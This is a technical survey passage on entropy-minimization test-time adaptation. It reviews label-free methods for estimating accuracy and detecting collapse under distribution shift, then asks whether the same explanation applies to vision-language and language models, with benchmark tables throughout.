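Garg and colleagues proposed thresholded confidence, which uses labeled source data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the model's source accuracy. The method then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold. In their tests, its estimates were usually at least twice as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they were less accurate when the target contained new subpopulations. On a benchmark of 17 groups of living things,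 the estimates were off by 4.2 percentage points when the subclasses stayed the same and by 11.4 when they were new.

A fourth method uses optimal transport to measure how far the model's outputs on the target data have moved from its outputs on familiar data.

### Weighted flips

Press and colleagues proposed to use entropy minimization itself as the measuring instrument. They reasoned that if a model's embeddings of a dataset are already well clustered, adaptation will change few predictions, and if they are badly clustered, it will change many. Their method, weighted flips, adapts the model for 1,000 steps and compares its predictions on 1,000 fixed images before and after. Each image whose predicted class changed adds its initial confidence percentile, from 0 to 1, to a total W, so an initially confident prediction counts for more. The estimated accuracy, in percent, is

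75.66 − 0.32 W + 0.00036 W²

The curve gives an estimated accuracy of 75.7% for a total of 0, 47.3% for 100 and 26.1% for 200. Press and colleagues fitted it on clean ImageNet images and the ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for tuning, then tested it on 23 datasets with a ResNet-50. The table shows the estimation errors in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Error on its worst dataset |
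|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 26.0 | 99.9 |
| Difference of confidence | 22.3 | 96.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | 11.8 | 99.9 |
| Optimal transport | 8.2 | 30.4 |
| Weighted flips | 5.8 | 21.6 |

The errors near 100 points come from a dataset of deliberately obfuscated images, on which the model was almost always wrong and almost always confident. Without each method's worst dataset, the average errors for thresholded confidence and weighted flips are much closer, at 7.8 and 5.0 points. On ImageNet-C, optimal transport was the most accurate, with an error of 2.2 points compared with 4.8 for weighted flips. The same curve worked fairly well for other networks, with average errors between 2.7 and 6.8 points on ten of the datasets.

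However, weighted flips estimates how accurate the model was before it adapted. It doesn't show whether adaptation helped, because a flip can correct a mistake or create one. In the six-point example, adaptation flips exactly one prediction after each shift. After the shift of 0.6, that flip corrects the model's only error, but after the shift of 1.2, it raises the number of errors from two to three.

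### Agreement between models

To tell whether adaptation helped, we need to estimate the model's target accuracy before and after it. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, obtained both estimates from a pattern across many networks. If we plot each model's source accuracy against its target accuracy, on a suitably stretched scale, the points often lie on a straight line. If we plot how often pairs of models agree on source data against how often they agree on target data, the points often lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so we can fit the line to agreement and use it to convert a model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

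The pattern breaks down under some shifts. Before adaptation, models with 92 to 95% accuracy on clean images ranged from 10% to 50% on some shifted datasets. After adaptation with Tent, the points moved back onto a line. This made the estimates much better on most benchmarks:

| Target data | Model's error before | Model's error after Tent | Estimate off by, before | Estimate off by, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
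| CIFAR-10-C | 31.4% | 15.4% | 5.9 points | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 59.0% | 41.1% | 7.2 points | 0.9 points |
| ImageNet-C | 80.4% | 56.6% | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Hospital tissue images | 34.1% | 14.4% | 13.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Wildlife cameras | 50.3% | 47.4% | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |

In the first four rows, the improvement is larger than the typical estimation error, so the estimates would normally show that adaptation had helped. For the wildlife cameras, the 2.9-point gain is about as large as the estimation errors, so the estimates could not show whether adaptation had helped.

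The line can be derived for a linear classifier with weights θ and two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and covariance Σ. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a shift only multiplies the means by α and the standard deviations by γ, it multiplies the value inside Φ by α/γ for every classifier. With α/γ = 0.75, a classifier with 95% source accuracy has 89% target accuracy.

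Kim and colleagues checked this in networks adapting to Gaussian noise. Before adaptation, the class means of the embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with those of clean images. Tent raised this to 0.99, but so did new normalization statistics alone, so most of this effect doesn't come from lowering entropy. Networks without batch normalization showed weaker patterns.

A close fit to a line doesn't mean that adaptation has worked well. On one ImageNet-C noise corruption, the points fit a line closely, but accuracy was still about 40 points lower than on clean images. The method also needs several models and some source data, though 5% of the source data worked nearly as well as all of it.

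The same pattern suggests choosing adaptation settings by accuracy on source data. Kim and colleagues compared this with choosing the settings with the lowest entropy or the highest mutual information. The table shows how many points of accuracy the chosen Tent model fell short of the best one.

| Target data | Lowest entropy | Highest mutual information | Highest source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
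| CIFAR-10-C | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 16.4 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 14.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Hospital tissue images | 32.3 | 23.5 | 0.6 |

Source accuracy avoids disasters because a collapsed model does badly on source data too.

### Warning signs before and during adaptation

A skewed distribution of predicted classes is a warning sign that can be seen before the first step. In tests by Nielen and colleagues, this skew preceded collapse. Their four tabulated cases are too few to set a threshold, and recognizing a skew requires a rough idea of the true class mix.

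Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate accuracy while the model adapts. They run each batch through the network ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of it, and count how often the predicted class differs from the ordinary prediction. In theory, if a family of models is calibrated, a typical member disagrees with another as often as it disagrees with the true label, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. An overconfident model breaks this rule, so Lee and colleagues multiply the disagreement by

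(H(p̄) / log K)^−3

where p̄ is the average prediction for the batch and K the number of classes. If disagreement is 10% and the predictions are evenly spread over the classes, the estimated error is 10%. If the entropy of the average prediction is only half its maximum, the estimate rises to 80%.

The correction matters most when adaptation fails. On CIFAR-100-C with changing corruptions, average confidence differed from Tent's accuracy by 58 points, while this method's estimate was off by 6. The method was less reliable in other cases, such as EATA on separate CIFAR-100-C corruptions, where it was off by 20 points. It also counts a skewed batch as a failure, so images sorted by class could cause false warnings.

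Lee and colleagues then reset the model whenever its estimated accuracy fell below 20% or five estimates in a row were lower than the five before. This raised accuracy by 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA, but lowered it by 5 to 6 points for three methods that were already stable. The average gain over six methods was 11.7 points, more than the 8.7 from resetting exactly when the corruption changed.

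Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm with a limit on false alarms, which they set at 20%. Using labeled source images, they choose an uncertainty threshold that separates right from wrong predictions, and they choose it again after every update, because entropy minimization lowers uncertainty everywhere. The model's error is then at least roughly

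share of target inputs above the threshold − share of source inputs above it but classified correctly

If these are 40% and 8%, the error is at least about 32%. The method raises an alarm when this lower bound, after subtracting a margin for chance, exceeds the original error on source data by more than a chosen tolerance. It raised an alarm for a model that Tent had collapsed into predicting a single class, and raised none on clean images.

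The limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about how uncertainty relates to error, which held in nearly all the reported tests but can't be checked without labels. The alarm also compares the adapted model's performance with the source model's performance on source data. Under severe noise, it sounded within 25 batches for every method tested, although the unadapted model can do even worse on such data. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't always mean the model should be reset.

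### Spurious features

Confidence, agreement and stability are all misleading if a model relies on a spurious feature. Garg and colleagues analyzed a model with one reliable signal and one spurious cue. Suppose the signal adds between 1 and 9 to the logit gap in favor of the right class, with all values equally likely, and the cue adds 3 in favor of the class it points to. In the source data, the cue points to the wrong class for 10% of inputs.

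| Target data | True accuracy | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 97.5% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Cue misleading for 90% | 77.5% | 85.8% | 77.5% |
| Cue misleading for 90%, signal only 1 to 3 | 10% | 74.4% | 55% |

In the second row, the thresholded confidence estimate is exactly right, as Garg and colleagues proved for this kind of shift. In the third row, the signal is too weak to overcome the cue, as with a small bird against a large background, and the estimate is 45 points too high.

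Weighted flips can fail in the same way. The earlier model with a weight of 1 on the signal and 2 on a reversed cue is 10% accurate. Entropy minimization increases its reliance on the cue, so no prediction flips and the estimated accuracy is as high as possible. In tests by Press and colleagues, weighted flips had their largest error, 21.6 points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs collected because classifiers get them wrong. Agreement between models also fails if they learned the same cue from the same data. The alarm by Schirmer and colleagues would probably not go off, because confident mistakes fall below its uncertainty threshold.

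### What a few labels add

Labeling a small number of target inputs avoids most of these problems. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, settings chosen using 100 randomly selected labels usually came within one point of the best choice. Label-free choices became less reliable on longer streams. Settings tuned on another dataset gave Tent 28.7% accuracy on a stream ten times the usual length, compared with 60.4% for the best settings.

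A label is most useful where two models disagree, because it shows which one is right. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose between an unchanged model and altered versions of it for each batch. On PACS, always using one altered version lost 5.8 points. Using it only for batches where it made fewer mistakes than the unchanged model on three labeled images gained 2.3 points. The labeled images must be representative, since a biased selection can make the wrong choice look more certain as labels accumulate.

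### An order of checks

Someone deciding whether to adapt a model could proceed as follows.

1. **Look at the unadapted model's predictions.** If one class is far more common than expected, or images arrive in class order, don't start with plain entropy minimization.
2. **Estimate the unadapted accuracy**, with thresholded confidence if labeled source data are available. If it is close to the source accuracy, leave the model alone, since adaptation has little to gain and often does slight harm on mild shifts.
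3. **Label about 100 random target inputs, if possible.** Compare the unadapted model, one with only new normalization statistics, and one adapted with entropy minimization. If two of them differ in correctness on 28 images and one is right on 20 of these, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.
4. **Label extra examples where a known cue is misleading**, such as waterbirds on land, and check them separately. A random sample may contain too few to reveal the problem.
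5. **If you adapt, keep the original parameters.** Reset when the estimated accuracy drops or predictions concentrate on a few classes without a reason in the data. If the reset model soon fails again, stop adapting.

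## Does the explanation carry over to language models and vision-language models?

The explanation carries over in part. In both kinds of model, lowering entropy can correct wrong answers if the confident predictions are mostly right at the start. The predictions are linked differently, though, because vision-language models combine predictions from several views of one image, while language models build an answer from many successive predictions. Most experiments on language models use mathematics and coding tasks close to what the models learned in training, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift.

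### One image, many views

CLIP and similar models get their class-name embeddings from short texts, called prompts, such as "a photo of a cat". Test-time prompt tuning replaces some of the fixed words with numbers that gradient descent can change. It adapts them to a single image, in the steps that *TAPS* (2025) describes:

1. Make many altered copies, or views, of the image, for example by cropping it.
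2. Compute the class probabilities for each view and keep only the views with the lowest entropy.
3. Average the predictions for those views and change the prompt to lower the entropy of the average.

The model then classifies the image with the new prompt, as *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on grass, and the model gives the whole image a 45% probability of "cat" and 55% of "sheep". Two close crops of the cat get 95% and 90% for "cat". If the method keeps only those two crops, their average is 92.5% "cat". Lowering the entropy of that average shifts the prompt toward "cat", which can also correct the answer for the whole image.

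The method uses only one image, so the explanation cannot rely on clusters of images. The views of that image resemble the neighbors in Wei and colleagues' expansion condition, where a crop of a cat is still a cat. The majority condition then requires most of the selected views to favor the right class.

This condition can fail when a confident view doesn't show the object. *Dual-Modality Anchor-Guided Filtering for Test-time Prompt Tuning* (2026) points out that many views miss the object or show mostly background, and that lowering entropy on them strengthens wrong predictions. If the method had kept two crops of grass, it would have become more certain of "sheep". To help choose the views, the paper uses detailed descriptions of each class written by a language model.

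### Why a language model can change its answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities, and usually draws the next token at random. Entropy minimization makes these distributions more confident at each position in answers the model wrote itself.

Lowering the entropy of a single prediction never changes its top class. A language model's answer can still change, because the model doesn't always pick the top token and each token it picks affects the ones after it.

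For example, suppose an answer takes ten steps, each with two possible tokens, only one of which is right. The table shows the chance of getting all ten right as the logits grow. In the last column, the right token has a probability of 40% at one step and 70% at the others.

| Logits multiplied by | Right token at 70% in every step | One step at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 6.7% |
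| 4 | 71.8% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 3.7% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% |

If the correct token is the most probable one at every step, lowering entropy always improves accuracy. If another token is more probable at even one step, accuracy first rises, because the model makes fewer random errors at other steps, and then falls to zero as the model becomes certain of the wrong token. This effect does not require shared parameters. Training a language model to minimize its entropy does change shared parameters, so, as in an image classifier, an update made for one answer also affects others.

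### Training on entropy alone

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested two ways of training a model to minimize entropy. EM-FT samples answers from the model and lowers the entropy at each position by gradient descent. EM-RL uses reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward is either minus the total token entropy or the log-probability of the whole answer.

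They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The entropy method used 60,000 prompts without answers, and the supervised methods used 60,000 with answers. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that here rewards correct answers.

| Training | Average of five math tests | LeetCode (programming) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
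| None | 24.9% | 26.1% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on labeled answers | 25.7% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| EM-FT, no labels | 40.2% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| RLOO, with labels | 43.9% | 28.3% | 26.7% |

Without labels, EM-FT achieved about four fifths of RLOO's gain in mathematics but no gain on LiveCodeBench. EM-RL was competitive with supervised reinforcement learning on most tests.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLOO raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the entropy methods reached 41.0% to 42.2%. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, all three entropy methods lowered accuracy from 22.4% to about 19%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence is a less reliable guide to correctness because Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviors that Qwen already has.

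Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, also used entropy as a reward. Their method, RENT, samples five answers per problem and rewards those with a lower average token entropy. It therefore chooses between whole answers, which helps if the more confident ones are right more often. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward only for putting the answer in the required format. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions:

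| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (high-school competition) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The gain on AIME is surprising for a model that starts out wrong 89% of the time. One possible reason for the gain is that the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If three of ten attempts give the right answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the right answer is the most common. This is the majority condition again, with possible answers in place of classes.

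Except on GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems. They trained without correct answers, so this is a fair test of adaptation to those problems, but it doesn't show that the model improved on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, the entropy reward beat the format reward for three of six models, but by more than about one point only for Mistral-7B (49.2% versus 39.3%).

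### Training for too long

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. After ten training steps on its own answers, the model's average score on six tests of mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. One problem can hardly teach a model new mathematics, so the training must mostly have helped the model use what it already knew.

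Accuracy then fell while the entropy kept falling, as in the last column of the ten-step example. Gao and colleagues call this overconfidence. Their results also depended on the starting model:

| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |
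| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained on correct answers | 49.3% | 44.5% |

These are peak scores, and runs identical except for the random seed could differ by a factor of two. The method also needed some label information, because the researchers chose a problem that the model solved only some of the time, and finding such a problem requires knowing the correct answer.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) found the same pattern for rewards based on a model's own signals. They helped base models early in training, sometimes as much as rewards for correct answers, but did little for instruction-tuned models.

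### Lowering entropy while answering

Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy without training. Their method, EM-INF, treats the logits at each position as free parameters, takes 5 to 15 gradient steps on them, and then samples a token. They prove that it can't change the top token, but it can reorder the less likely ones. They compared it with a simpler method that lowers the temperature at each position until the entropy reaches a target.

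| Average of five math tests | Ordinary sampling | Always the top token | Adjusted temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 45.1% | 45.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 19.6% | 23.1% | 21.7% |

The simpler method did better for two of the three models, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the gradient steps. The differences may also be partly due to chance. Ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.1, which is close to always taking the top token, and two of the tests have only 83 and 90 problems.

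On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, EM-INF raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on full problems from 4.6% to 10.7%, compared with 7.6% for the adjusted temperature. The benchmark has only 80 full problems, so the gain is about five problems at most.

The experiment closest to test-time adaptation comes from *ZeroSiam*, which keeps two versions of each prediction from drifting apart. *ZeroSiam* updated a small set of added weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the model worked through four sets of math problems.

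| | MATH500 | CollegeMath | AIME 2024 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.2% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Tent | 50.0% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 20.6% |
| *ZeroSiam* | 52.6% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 22.1% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so these scores correspond to one, two and four correct answers. On the other three sets, Tent lowered average accuracy by about 0.1 points and *ZeroSiam* raised it by 1.9. Plain entropy minimization therefore had almost no effect on this model, as Agarwal and colleagues also found when they trained the same model.

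### Format, temperature and the training algorithm

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still lose the point because the grading program can't find its answer. In their post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including three that use confidence as a reward. They found that most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models well below the official ones, and that some trained models did worse than the original model when evaluated correctly. Using the right answer format, extracting answers better and setting the recommended temperature could produce the same gains without training.

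The format control in the RENT experiments addresses part of this criticism. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% across the five benchmarks before training, 52.8% after training with the format reward, and 57.7% after training with the entropy reward. Format therefore accounts for about a third of the gain.

The evidence is mixed on whether a lower temperature alone could explain RENT's gains. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.8 and didn't report the untrained model's results at lower temperatures. Agarwal and colleagues found that the same model scored 74.2% on MATH when it always chose the most likely token, so a low temperature alone probably can't explain RENT's 82.3%. On the 83 AMC problems, however, they reached 50.6% without training by adjusting the temperature, close to RENT's 51.8%.

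The training algorithm alone can also make a model more confident. RENT uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good actions, the model drifted toward the one it already preferred. This may be why even random rewards raised RENT's starting model to an average of 52.8%, the same as the format reward.

The most puzzling result is that raising entropy can also improve accuracy. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang reproduced an earlier finding of this kind by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one example, with higher entropy as the only reward. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 steps. If both raising and lowering entropy produce large gains on base models of this family, lower entropy can't be the whole explanation. A change in format or style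 caused by both kinds of training could explain the gains, but this experiment doesn't establish one.

### When a more certain model is more often right

In image classification, entropy was a useful signal because confident predictions were usually right. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state a similar requirement for language models. As a model writes out its reasoning, its uncertainty about the final answer changes. They require that, averaged over the steps that reduce this uncertainty,

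log (probability of the right answer after the step / probability before it) > 0

They also prove that a fall in entropy doesn't guarantee that the right answer becomes more likely. To test how often the two go together, they sampled answers from sixteen models at several points in their reasoning and computed the correlation between the entropy of the final answer and the negative log of the right answer's probability. A positive correlation means the right answer tended to become more likely as the model became more certain.

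| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

A negative value means the right answer became less likely as the model grew more certain, which is direct evidence of confident mistakes. The last row shows that, for the same model, the signal can be reliable on easy problems and misleading on hard ones. The difference between the two base models is consistent with the larger gains from entropy minimization on Qwen.

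A positive correlation doesn't guarantee that entropy minimization will help, though. The correlation is fairly strong for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but entropy minimization barely improved the model. Instruction-tuned models may already have made most of the easy gains. The study also measured only how entropy and correctness change together, not the effect of lowering entropy.

Token entropy is a less direct signal than answer entropy, because a model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence near the end of a response predicted accuracy much better than confidence at the start, but confidence on the tokens of the final answer alone predicted it poorly.

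### What these experiments cover

Language models also have shared parameters and a good starting model, but they lack a short, fixed list of classes. Image methods can prevent collapse by keeping the predicted classes balanced. A language model can't use that safeguard, and it could reach zero entropy by repeating one character after every prompt. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty to EM-RL for moving too far from the original model.

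Test-time prompt tuning is meant for distribution shift, but the language-model gains come mostly from familiar kinds of mathematics and programming. The improvement from training on one wind-pressure problem did extend to logic puzzles and code, but the unadapted model may have done badly on those tasks because of its answer format and random slips, without any shift in the inputs. None of these experiments compares gains on familiar inputs with gains on shifted ones, as ImageNet-C allows for image classifiers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expect the link between entropy and correctness to weaken on unfamiliar data, but they did not test this.

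In the closest test of a mismatch between training and use, the model predicts a particular person's values from a few statements about them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct relies on general assumptions from its training, which may not fit the individual. Its accuracy was 65.9% at first, and 66.0%, 66.0% and 66.3% with the three entropy methods.
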